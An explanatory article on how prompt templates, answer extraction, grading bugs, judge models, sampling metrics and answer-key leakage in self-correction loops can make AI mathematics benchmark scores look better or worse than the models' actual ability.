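# How evaluation bugs and harness design can pass for gains in AI mathematical ability

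## What goes into a mathematics score

A mathematics benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers that researchers use to compare AI models and track their progress. The score is usually the percentage of problems solved. Besides the model, it depends on the prompt, how long the model can work, whether it can run programs, and the code that marks the answers. A change or mistake in any of these can move the score even when the model stays the same.

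AI solved several notable open problems in 2026, so doubting a score does not mean doubting that AI has made progress in mathematics. Howlett's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (2026) described how OpenAI used its GPT-5.6 Sol model in July to prove the cycle double cover conjecture. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an AI-generated solution to a problem about fluid motion that had been open for roughly 90 years. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude, which Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) called an "astonishing" achievement. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write statements and proofs so that a computer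 can check them. A day later, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the statement and proof as correct. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported four further machine checks, all without errors. A checked proof is valid whatever software helped to find it, whereas a benchmark percentage depends on the software used to produce it.

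### One problem, from prompt to percentage

A problem of the kind found in MATH, a 2021 benchmark of competition problems, might ask for the sum of the infinite series 1 + 2/9 + 4/81 + …. The correct sum, 9/7, is in the answer key, the list of reference answers.

A test begins when a program pastes the problem into a prompt template, which may tell the model to reason step by step and to put its final answer in a box, using a typesetting command that frames the result. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, found that four popular implementations of GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, each used a different template. Their default temperature, a setting for how much randomness enters the model's choice of words, ranged from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one recent model, the average score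 moved between 74% and 80%, a difference that could be due to chance with so few questions.

Older models were more sensitive to prompt style. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tested two common prompt styles on a set of school science questions. Switching from one to the other raised Mistral-7B's score from 50.1% to 72.4% and lowered GPT-NeoX-20B's from 38.0% to 26.6%, so the gap between the two models grew from 12 points to 46.

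The program then sends the prompt to the model, often through a company that hosts it, and the choice of host can affect the score. Epoch AI found that some hosts returned empty responses and others cut responses off short of the length they advertised. One host never received the requested level of reasoning effort through an intermediary service, so a model performed the same at all three levels.

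Some tests also allow tool calls. For the series above, the model might write a short Python program. The surrounding software runs the program and returns the output, which the model uses to continue. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, Epoch AI estimated that replacing this software changes the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

The loop stops when the model gives an answer or exhausts its budget, which is a limit on tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), money, time or attempts. A model that runs out of tokens halfway through summing the series scores zero, the same as a model that cannot sum it. If the software has collected several attempts, it must also choose which answer to submit.

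The prompt, tools, control loop, limits and retries together form the harness, also called a scaffold. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that a test of an "agent" tests the harness and the model together.

Then the checker decides whether the submitted answer is correct. The model may have written 9/7, 1 2/7 or "nine sevenths". The same content can take many forms, and the best automatic tools for recognising equivalent forms are the models being tested. Biderman and colleagues call this the Key Problem. A common workaround is to require a fixed format and compare answers mechanically, but then an answer in the wrong format scores nothing. For this reason, Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% on GPQA-Diamond on Epoch AI's benchmarking hub, below the 25% expected from guessing blindly among four options.

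Last, the program averages over problems, and the score can depend on how it does this. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026), a study of multilingual training, measured one model's gain on MATH as 34.80 points when it pooled all 5,000 problems and as 36.07 when it averaged over the seven subject groups.

The evaluation setup is all of this taken together: harness, checker, version of the problem set and way of reaching the model.

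### Bugs and design choices

A bug keeps the setup from working as its author intended, while a design choice works as intended but still affects what the score measures.

EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness, a widely used package for running benchmarks, had a bug in one of its scores for MATH until August 2025. The score came from Math-Verify, a program that reads and compares mathematical expressions. Math-Verify uses the box around an answer to locate the expression, but the package removed the box from the reference answer before passing it on. When the reference answer was a bare 9/7 in typesetting code, Math-Verify extracted nothing, and a model that had correctly answered 9/7 got zero. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports that when the benchmark's own reference solutions were submitted for marking as a check, they scored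 about 70%.

Requiring a boxed answer is a defensible design choice, but it can greatly affect the score. In the training run behind the 34.80-point gain, *Outside the Purview of the Reward* found that the share of responses with a boxed answer rose from 55.2% to 91.6%, while accuracy among the boxed answers changed little. Nearly all of the gain accompanied the increase in boxing. This does not show that the earlier unboxed answers were right, since the researchers had not re-marked them and the mix of problems with boxed answers may also have changed. But the score measured solving and boxing together, so it cannot by itself show how much solving improved.

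Some cases are hard to classify as either a bug or a design choice. Anthropic reports that the checker for CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, rejected "96.12" where the key had "96.124991…". Anthropic treated this as a bug, surely rightly, but the code alone could not have shown that, since the benchmark's author might have wanted that much precision. The distinction is still useful in practice because a bug needs to be fixed and the test rerun, while a design choice needs to be disclosed and kept the same on both sides of any comparison.

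### Three routes to a false gain

A gain is the new score minus the baseline, which is the score of an earlier model or a simpler method. It can be false because the new score is inflated, the baseline is deflated, or the setup changed between the two measurements.

A score can be inflated simply because the software records failures as successes. *Position* (2026), which draws on the building of a 3,700-line harness for machine-learning research tasks, describes a mismatch between two parts of the system that caused every script failure to be recorded as a success. Neither the software's own tests nor inspection of the output revealed the bug, and the developers found it only by searching through the database.

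More often, the new method exploits a shortcut in the evaluation. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) audited the gains reported for methods of evolving AI agents, on benchmarks that included the AIME 2025 mathematics contest. Where the evaluation allowed a shortcut, adding a single rule to the baseline matched the reported gain, and repairing the evaluation shrank that gain to near zero. Adding one rule did not reproduce every gain, but on several benchmarks the reported gain was larger than the gap between the repaired baseline's score and 100%, so a real improvement of that size was impossible.

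A baseline score that is too low is harder to notice, because people rarely inspect the number they hope to beat. *Hints, Critics, and Teachers* (2026) compared ways of training a model on mathematics problems with images, using a scorer that searched for set patterns in the responses. The researchers read roughly 340 responses by hand and found that the scorer had penalised each version of the model differently. One version's score on a test set fell to 6.9% entirely because of a parsing bug. If that version had been the baseline, almost any other would have appeared to be a large improvement. A fault that affects both sides of a comparison equally distorts it much less, but a parsing fault will seldom affect both equally, because models phrase their answers differently.

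The setup can also change between two measurements. A bug that lowers scores hides ability until somebody fixes it, and then scores jump. Anyone who compares a MATH score from the faulty EleutherAI package with a later score from the corrected one will count the repair as mathematical progress. Anthropic gives a drastic case from CORE-Bench, where its model Opus 4.5 went from 42% to 95%, with no change to the model itself, after researchers fixed bugs and moved to a less constrained scaffold.

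*SciCode-Verified* (2026) isolated this effect for scientific programming by taking programs that models had written for a faulty version of the benchmark and marking them again, unchanged, with corrected tests. GPT-5.5's total rose from 160 solved subproblems to 200. When the model made a fresh attempt with corrected problem descriptions as well, it solved 273. So 40 of the 113 extra subproblems came from the marking alone. The higher figure is the better estimate of what the model could do, but plotting 160 and 273 as two points in time would make corrections to the benchmark look like progress in the model.

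### One attempt or many

A model's answer to the same problem can vary between attempts, so "the share of problems solved" is ambiguous without the number of attempts. The simplest measure, pass@1, is the expected share of problems solved in a single attempt, while pass@k is the share solved in at least one of k attempts.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced the usual way of estimating pass@k. For each problem the evaluator generates n attempts, with n at least as large as k, counts the c correct ones, and computes

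pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct one, so subtracting it from 1 leaves the share with at least one success. The benchmark score is the mean of these values over problems.

Estimating the success rate p from the sample and computing 1 − (1−p)^k instead gives a biased result, as Chen and colleagues show. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, so that its true pass@2 is 75%, and the evaluator draws two attempts. This method gives 0% with no successes, 75% with one and 100% with two. Weighted by how often each outcome occurs, these average 62.5%. The formula with C gives 0%, 100% and 100%, which average to the correct 75%. That formula requires the attempts to be independent draws, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses, and n must be reasonably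 large relative to k for a stable estimate.

Neither pass@1 nor pass@k specifies how to choose one answer from several attempts. Majority voting selects the most common answer. Best-of-n generates n attempts and selects the one that some rule ranks highest, for example the one to which the model assigned the highest probability.

A model might solve each problem in half of a benchmark with probability 0.6 per attempt and never solve the other half. Its pass@1 would be 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%, and its pass@8 would be 0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁸), or 49.97%.

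| How eight attempts count | Score of the same model |
|---|---|
| Average over single attempts (pass@1) | 30% |
| Majority vote, if all wrong answers to a problem agree | about 36% |
| Majority vote, if all wrong answers differ | nearly 50% |
| Best-of-8, selection no better than random | 30% |
| Best-of-8, selection always finds a correct attempt if there is one | about 50% |
| At least one correct (pass@8) | about 50% |

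Every row is accurate, but a developer who reports the last row for a new model and the first row for an old one would show a 20-point gain even if the two models were identical. The additional attempts raise the score only by making the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, and the second half of the benchmark remains unsolved in every row.

Scores for real models vary just as widely. On 164 programming problems, Chen and colleagues scored one version of their Codex model at 37.7% with a single attempt. Picking the attempt with the highest average log-probability out of 100 gave 44.5%. Using the grading tests to pick the attempt gave 77.5%; such access to the right answer is called an oracle. The best settings also depend on the metric. For one smaller model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since more varied attempts help when only one of the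 100 has to succeed.

Even the ranking of two models can change with the number of attempts allowed per problem. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) constructs an example in which one model solves three problems with probabilities 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, and another solves them with probabilities 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. The first model scores higher with one attempt (pass@1), 53% to 13%. With 20 attempts it scores lower, about 67% to 84%, because it is still very unlikely to solve the hardest problem, while the second model has a fair chance on all three.

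### How much can be chance

Two scores can also differ through luck alone. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the problems in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar ones, and asks how far the score might stray from the average over the pool. If each of n problems counts as right or wrong and the score is p, the standard error is

√(p(1−p)/n).

A score of 50% on a 30-question contest has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, and a score of 19% on 48 problems has a standard error of about 6. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the contest score is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 32% to 68%. On the 5,000 problems of MATH, the standard error is at most 0.7 points, so a small difference between scores can be meaningful there but is weak evidence on a single contest.

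Comparisons are noisier still, because both scores have error. If two models each score near 50% on 30 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 13 points. If both answered the same questions, the evaluator can reduce this error by analysing the difference question by question, because the same problems tend to be hard for different models. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the standard error drops to 9 points. Miller recommends this paired analysis whenever feasible.

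Repeating the test averages out the model's inconsistency on each problem, but it doesn't reduce the error that comes from which problems happened to be in the set. For the imaginary model above, on 30 problems, the standard error is 8.4 points with one attempt per problem and 5.9 with eight, and it would never fall below 5.5 however many attempts were made. Related problems also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. MGSM, a set of school mathematics questions, has 2,500 items, but they are 250 problems in several languages. When Miller allowed for that in real data, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

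The standard error formula accounts only for chance, so it misses bugs that distort every run in the same direction. At a score of 70% on MATH, the standard error is about 0.6 points, whereas a grading bug lowered the score of the benchmark's own solutions by 30 points, to 70%.

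## How answers are extracted and marked, from 2021

Two benchmarks from 2021 set the pattern for marking mathematics by machine. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2021) introduced the harder MATH benchmark, which has 7,500 training problems and 5,000 test problems. The models tested in that paper scored between 3.0% and 6.9% on MATH, while a student who did not like mathematics got 8 of 20 sampled problems right.

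Both groups let the model write out its working and marked only the final answer. A program can compare two short answers far more easily than it can follow an argument. But it has to find the answer in the model's text and decide whether it means the same as the answer in the key. An error in either step can distort the score, sometimes by tens of percentage points.

### Finding the answer

The usual method is to ask the model to mark its final answer, then search for the marker. In MATH the marker is the box. Google's Minerva model used a sentence. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), the worked examples in the prompt all ended with "The final answer is …. I hope it is correct", and the marking program extracted whatever filled the gap. The GSM8K checker in XTuner, a model-training package, has a strict setting that accepts only a number after four hash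 signs and a flexible one that takes the last number it finds. The checker reads only the last 300 characters of a long response, so it can miss a correct answer followed by a long closing remark.

A small error in the search pattern used to extract answers can cut an answer short. *Min-$k$ Sampling* (2026), a paper on how models choose their next word, used a pattern that ends the answer at the first full stop. As printed, the pattern would extract only the 0 from "The final answer is 0.5".

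Reasoning models write long deliberations before they answer, which makes the search harder. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, ran five of them and varied the extraction rule. These are the GSM8K scores for two of the models, Qwen3-32B and a smaller DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B:

| How the program gets the answer | Qwen3-32B | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
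| Strict match | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| Flexible match | 33.3% | 85.1% |
| Several phrasings of "the answer is" | 89.6% | 83.4% |
| Special format, with an instruction in the prompt | 93.5% | 85.8% |
| Model restates its answer | 95.0% | 91.1% |

The smaller model leads by 52 points with the flexible rule and trails by 8 with the special format. Nobody would believe that Qwen3-32B solves only 3% of school word problems, so the first row does little harm. The score of 89.6% is also too low, but it looks plausible.

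For the last row, Jo and colleagues gave the model its own response followed by the word "Answer:" and had it continue from there. This handles unusual formats, but it changes the test slightly. The restated answer can differ from the original, and a model that ran out of tokens gets another chance to answer.

### Comparing it with the key

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote rules that convert equivalent answers into the same string. Their checker ignores spaces, lets the model include or omit units, treats 0.5 and 1/2 as the same, and allows the factors of a polynomial in any order. They thought these rules covered nearly all the equivalent forms that would occur.

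Minerva's checker added symbolic comparison. It passed both answers to SymPy, an algebra program, which subtracted one from the other and tested whether the difference simplified to zero. This test recognises (x−1)² and x² − 2x + 1 as equal without a special rule. Symbolic comparison made little difference at the time. In the largest published majority-vote comparison for Minerva, the score on MATH was 42.0% without SymPy, against 43.4% in the main results.

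The difference can now be much larger. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) marked the same 4,000 Qwen3-8B responses to MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of MATH, in three ways. A scorer that looked for a line beginning "Answer:", as the prompt had requested, gave 18.55%. Letting it also read boxed answers, the format Qwen3 had learned, raised the score to 78.15%. Replacing string comparison with Math-Verify, which uses SymPy, gave 96.35%.

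Code that compares answers symbolically or numerically can also have bugs. For a second test set of university science questions, the Minerva paper printed a function that accepts two numbers as equal if they differ by less than 1% of their mean. When both numbers are −5, their difference is 0, which is not less than 1% of their mean, −0.05. When both are 0, the difference and the threshold are both 0, so the test fails again. If the evaluation ran this code as printed, a model got no credit for correctly answering −5 or 0.

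In May 2025, the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* called it crucial to put a box around the reference answer before giving it to Math-Verify, because parsing the bare answer could change the expression.

To illustrate both steps, suppose a cyclist covers 3 km in 8 minutes at a steady speed, and the problem is to find how far she rides each minute. The answer key has 3/8. A strict parser takes only what is in the box and compares it with the key character by character. A lenient parser takes the box's contents if there is a box, and otherwise the last number or fraction in the response. It then drops any units and compares values.

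| End of the response | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| 3/8, in a box | right | right |
| 0.375, in a box | wrong | right |
| 3/8 km, in a box | wrong | right |
| "So she rides 3/8 km", no box | wrong | right |
| "So she rides 3/8 km. To check, in 8", cut off by the token limit | wrong | wrong |

All five responses reach the right value, yet the strict parser scores them at 20% and the lenient one at 80%. The lenient score would have been 100% if the token limit had cut off the last response four words earlier. However, the lenient rule would also give full marks to a response that ended "so the answer cannot be 3/8".

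### Many versions of one benchmark

Researchers who adopt a benchmark often rewrite its code to suit their own models and software. In their 2024 paper on maintaining EleutherAI's evaluation package, Biderman and colleagues compared this to a game of telephone, in which details disappear as one group passes the benchmark to the next. They cited a comparison in which three implementations of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, gave widely different scores and ranked the models differently. They also warned that the patterns used to extract answers favour models whose phrasing resembles the format the benchmark's creators expected. Without the extraction code or the model's outputs, an outsider cannot tell whether an answer was marked wrong because it was incorrect or because of its format.

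The lm-evaluation-harness package now lets evaluators mark the same responses with more than one parser. Its *scoring and metrics* documentation gives an example with a strict and a flexible filter. A large gap between the two scores is a good reason to read some of the responses.

### A leaderboard marked again

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ran a popular leaderboard on an old version of EleutherAI's package. For GSM8K, the software stopped a model's response at the first colon. Llama 3 models often wrote lines like "First, find out how many cups Greg needs:", so the software cut off the rest of their solution. In *GSM8K Evaluation has a serious bug/oversight*, ArkaAbacus reported that removing the colon rule raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's score from 85.8% to 90.9%, and the score of Smaug, a model derived from it, from 67.8% to 88.9%.

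The leaderboard team knew about the problem, but replied that they had frozen the code so that every model faced the same setup, and that the advantages and disadvantages should even out across tasks. Under that setup, however, Smaug scored 18 points below Llama when the real gap was about 2.

MATH scoring had a similar problem after the leaderboard moved to newer code. In *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, ChuckMcSneed asked why that model scored so far below related models. The leaderboard team answered that the model was not using Minerva's closing sentence, and that mathematically correct answers in any other format did not count.

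In February 2025 Hugging Face replaced the answer checker on its Open LLM Leaderboard and re-evaluated all 3,751 models ever submitted. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reported that, on the leaderboard's 1,324 hardest MATH problems, the new checker credited the average model with 61 more correct answers, a gain of 4.66 percentage points. The old checker had extracted nothing from a response that ended "the sum of the infinite geometric series is 7/9". It had also failed on intervals, matrices and percentages, and had treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different.

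Gains varied widely around the average because the old checker had marked the models unevenly. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled, and those for DeepSeek models, which usually box their answers, almost tripled. On the algebra subsets, some models gained nearly 90 points. The top 20 for mathematics changed completely, and Nvidia's AceMath models moved to the front. On the overall leaderboard, which also covers other subjects, the top four kept their places, but many models climbed 200 places or more. The models had not improved at mathematics. The old rankings had partly depended on whether a model wrote "I hope it is correct" in its answer.

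### Wrong answers that pass

Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested three popular checkers on responses from a DeepSeek model. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were right, but on one hard set of problems they accepted only 78% of the right answers. This error became more common as models became stronger, because harder questions tend to have more complicated answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, describes an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% of which were correct.

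False positives are rarer with such checkers but still occur. The same audit found one that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more, as happens when a checker allows a relative error of one part in 10,000. That tolerance is sensible for measurements but wrong for counting problems. The Skywork team found that two other commonly used checkers produced more false positives and more false negatives than Math-Verify.

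Even a perfect answer checker would pass some bad solutions because, as Cobbe and colleagues noted, a model can reach the right final answer through flawed reasoning. Only grading the argument itself can catch this, which is much harder.

### A second model as judge

A language model can also mark answers, by reading the problem and checking whether the response agrees with the reference answer. This handles unexpected phrasing well, but the result depends on the judge's ability and biases. Jo and colleagues had different models mark Qwen3-32B's answers to a set of trivia questions. Qwen3-32B itself gave them a score of 3.1%, while a small DeepSeek model gave them 93.9%. Human checks showed that Qwen3-32B tended to reject correct answers and the DeepSeek model tended to accept wrong ones.

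Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, examined Omni-MATH, a benchmark of 4,428 Olympiad-level problems, and its judge model, Omni-Judge. A mathematician reviewed the whole set, edited 647 problems and tagged 247 as unsuitable for ordinary marking. Of these, 115 asked for a proof, 61 involved an image and 54 asked for an estimate; a few had more than one tag. For 28 of the image problems, GPT-5 correctly responded that it lacked the information to solve them. Omni-Judge marked 27 of those responses wrong, and a second judge, GPT-5 mini, marked all 28 wrong.

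Another problem asked for the smallest positive integer that did not appear in any question at a particular contest. GPT-5 correctly answered 22, although it could not have worked that out without the question papers. Both the problem and the mark were therefore useless as evidence of mathematical ability.

The researchers then had both judges mark five models on the remaining 4,181 problems:

| Model | Omni-Judge | GPT-5 mini |
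|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.43% | 89.93% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.99% | 86.87% |
| GPT-5 | 83.47% | 84.53% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.45% | 82.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.93% | 79.29% |

Gemini moves from third place to first when the judge changes. The two judges' scores for it differ by 3.3 points on the easiest quarter of the problems and by 12 points on the hardest quarter.

To find out which judge was right, two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the judges disagreed. Excluding faulty problems and reference answers, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of these cases, usually because it misjudged whether two expressions were equivalent. For example, it failed to recognize that 1/2 + √93/6 equals (3 + √93)/6. This is strong evidence against Omni-Judge but weaker evidence for GPT-5 mini, since the sample could not reveal mistakes that both judges made.

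GPT-5's scores under Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini differ by about one point, or some 44 answers, although the two judges disagreed on 338. Omni-Judge must therefore have rejected roughly 190 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted, and accepted roughly 150 that GPT-5 mini rejected. Errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out, so the similar scores were poor evidence that the marking was sound.

The reference answers were also wrong or incomplete in 11 of the 100 sampled cases. One problem asked for all pairs of positive integers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key listed four pairs, but 9 and 2 also work, since 17 divides 85. GPT-5 had found the complete infinite family of solutions, but GPT-5 mini followed its instructions and marked the answer wrong because it disagreed with the key.

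### Why errors matter more near the top

If a model truly solves a share a of the problems, and the checker rejects a share f of right answers and accepts a share g of wrong ones, the expected score is

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)g.

Suppose f is 10% and g is zero, so the checker rejects a tenth of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones. A model that solves 6.9% of MATH, as the best one did in 2021, scores 6.2%, which is a small error. A model that solves 96% scores 86.4%, a loss of almost ten points, which is more than the gap between most leading models.

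A checker that rejects right answers can reverse the ranking of two models. If one model solves 94% of the problems and another 97%, but the checker rejects 2% of the first model's right answers and 8% of the second's, their scores are 92.1% and 89.2%. False positives raise scores instead, and they matter most for weak models, which give more wrong answers for the checker to accept.

Errors in the answer key also limit the score a model can earn by answering correctly. If three of a test's 100 reference answers are wrong, a model that solves every problem scores 97%, and it can score higher only by reproducing the errors. At a score of 50%, the same three errors would be hard to notice among the model's real mistakes. Faulty problems later caused trouble on the much harder FrontierMath benchmark as well.

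### Learning the format

In the multilingual training run, a gain on MATH came with a rise in boxed answers. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* reports a clearer case of a format change that looked like a gain in mathematical ability. Its author trained Qwen3-8B, without an answer key, to write shorter responses, which cut the average length on MATH-500 from about 4,900 tokens to 2,050. Accuracy rose from 18.55% to 84.97% with the scorer that looked only for an "Answer:" line, but fell from 96.35% to 93.00% with Math-Verify.

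Neither change is good evidence about mathematical ability. The trained model had begun to write the "Answer:" line that the prompt requested, often without a box, and Math-Verify could not parse some of these answers. A fourth scorer that handled both formats raised the trained model's score by 3.23 points, to 96.23%, and the original model's by at most 0.73 points. Accuracy had therefore stayed the same or fallen by up to about one point, while the strict scorer showed a gain of 66 points.

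Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that a checker accepts, can teach format in the same way. Biderman and colleagues describe developers who did this deliberately, tuning their models to the Hugging Face leaderboard's format instead of improving the abilities the leaderboard was meant to measure.

The usual advice, repeated in the scorer comparison, is to mark both models with the same scorer. That is necessary but would not have been enough here, because the 66-point gain came from using one scorer, unchanged, before and after training. The scorer must also parse both models' answers equally well, and the surest way to check this is to read a sample of the responses it rejected.

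## Repeated sampling, search and self-correction, from 2022

In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) raised the GSM8K score of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% by running the model 40 times on each problem instead of once and submitting the most common answer. They did not change the model, the worked examples in its prompt or the marking.

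Researchers have since proposed more elaborate ways to use extra computation on a problem. Some of the gains they reported are real, but others came from giving the procedure access to the answer key or comparing it with a baseline that used far less computation.

### Four procedures on one problem

Suppose the problem is to count the positive divisors of 360. Since 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5, the answer is (3+1)(2+1)(1+1) = 24. An easy mistake is to multiply the exponents without adding one to each, which gives 6.

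In majority voting, which Wang and colleagues call self-consistency, the program sends the same prompt several times with some randomness, so that the responses differ, and submits the most common answer. If five responses end in 24, 6, 24, 23 and 24, it submits 24. The method relies on correct solutions agreeing with each other more often than wrong ones do. It helped strong models most. The best GPT-3 version and PaLM each gained 17.9 points on GSM8K, while the much weaker UL2-20B went from 4.1% to 7.3%.

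A large vote settles on the model's most common answer, whether or not it is right. Suppose the correct answer is 24. If a model answers 24 in 40% of attempts and 6 in 30%, a large enough vote will almost always be right. If it answers 6 in 40% and 24 in 30%, the vote will almost always be wrong, although pass@k still approaches 100% as k grows.

Best-of-n sampling needs a way to rank the attempts. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each GSM8K training problem, labelled each by whether its final answer was right, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the label. On a test problem, the first model writes 100 solutions and the program submits the one that the verifier rates highest. A good verifier can pick out a single right answer among 99 wrong ones, which a vote cannot do. The verifier raised the score about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size.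 With one of the smaller models, accuracy rose up to 400 solutions per problem and then fell, probably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier rates highest.

Tree search scores partial solutions instead of complete ones. The model proposes several first steps, such as factorising 360 into primes, listing its divisors one by one, or writing it as 36 × 10. The program scores each step, keeps the highest-scoring ones and asks the model to continue from there. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes systems that take the score from the model's own probabilities, from a prompt that asks the model to rate the step, or from a trained verifier.

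A self-correction loop works on one solution at a time. The model answers 6, reviews its solution in response to a second prompt, and uses the review to answer again in response to a third. In a variant from *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), the model looks for its first wrong step and restarts just before it. On the divisor problem, it would keep the correct factorisation and redo only the rest.

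| Procedure | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|
| Single attempt | 1 |
| Majority vote, as in Wang and colleagues | 40 |
| Best-of-n, as in Cobbe and colleagues | 100 to write, 100 to score |
| Tree search over three steps, keeping the best two and trying three continuations of each | 15 to write, 15 to score |
| Self-correction, two rounds | 5 |

The number of model calls is a rough measure of compute, because a call in tree search may generate a single line, while one in voting produces a whole solution.

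### Consulting the answer key

A self-correction loop needs a rule for when to stop. One possible rule uses the answer key:

1. The model answers the problem.
2. The program compares the answer with the key. If they match, it stops and records a success.
3. If they differ, it tells the model that the answer was wrong and asks again.
4. After five wrong answers, it records a failure.

Suppose a model attempts 100 problems and solves 40 every time, 40 half the time and 20 never. Its pass@1 is 60%. Under this loop it solves 40 + 40 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or about 79, even if every retry ignores the earlier attempts. A paper that reports this pass@5 of 79% as the model's accuracy "with self-correction" and compares it with 60% shows a 19-point gain, but nobody could get that gain on a new problem, because step 2 requires the correct answer. The same error occurs if the program collects five answers and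 submits whichever one matches the key.

The key also protects right answers from revision. Suppose a model starts with accuracy a, and one round of self-correction repairs a share f of its wrong answers and spoils a share b of its right ones. The new accuracy is

a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f,

which is an improvement only if (1 − a)f is greater than ab. At 60% accuracy, f must be more than 1.5 times b. At 90%, it must be more than nine times b. When the key stops the loop at the first right answer, b is zero and the score cannot fall.

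Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, ran the same kind of loop with and without the key, for up to two rounds. These are their GSM8K results:

| Model | First answer | After correction, key decides when to stop | After two rounds, no key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% | not tested | 90.0% |
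| Llama-2-70B | 62.0% | not tested | 36.5% |

Only GPT-3.5 answered the full test set. The other models answered 200 questions, so GPT-4-Turbo's drop amounts to three questions and could be chance, but Llama-2's drop is too large to be chance. Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time, and its changes more often made a right answer wrong than a wrong answer right.

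On CommonsenseQA, a test with five options per question, using the answer key raised GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 89.7%. Most of that gain requires no reasoning. Once the key has ruled out the first answer, guessing two of the other four options at random would find the right one half the time, which would raise the score to 87.9%.

Huang and colleagues concluded that the models of the time could not reliably judge their own reasoning, and so could not correct it without outside feedback. They did not dispute that models benefit from good outside feedback, such as the error messages from running a program.

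They attributed the positive results in two earlier papers to the use of the answer key. A review by Kamoi and colleagues, covering work up to May 2024, describes how each paper used it. RCI, a 2023 prompting method, used the correct answers to decide when to stop. The RCI paper also reported results without the key, which Kamoi and colleagues class as negative. Reflexion, another 2023 method, used the correct answers to generate feedback in its question-answering experiments, but its game and programming experiments used signals that would be available in practice.

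Using the answer key can be legitimate if the paper discloses it and the research question calls for it. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) tested whether training on a rule-discovery puzzle made models better at abandoning a failed line of reasoning. On problems from AIME 2025, the program told the model when its answer was wrong and let it retry up to five times. This is a reasonable way to compare how two versions of a model respond to criticism, as long as nobody quotes the result as an ordinary AIME score.

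### Models trained to reason

If the models in the 2023 experiments had learned to review their work, they had done so only as a by-product of general training. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning has since become the dominant way to teach models to reason and correct themselves. The 2023 result therefore may not hold for current models.

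*First Try Matters* (2025) compared the first answer that reasoning models reached in their long responses with their final answer. The text after the first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4% to 3.5%. Reviewing no longer did harm, but the gain was small for the number of tokens used. The comparison leaves out any mistakes that the models caught before their first answer, so it probably understates how much they correct themselves.

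Samanta and colleagues found a much larger effect in some models. They ran their loop on six benchmarks, four of them mathematical, and had each model check its own work without the answer key. The scores of the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models changed by between −0.4 and +3.9 points. OpenAI's open-weight reasoning models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, gained 15.9 and 22.2 points. They were also much better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

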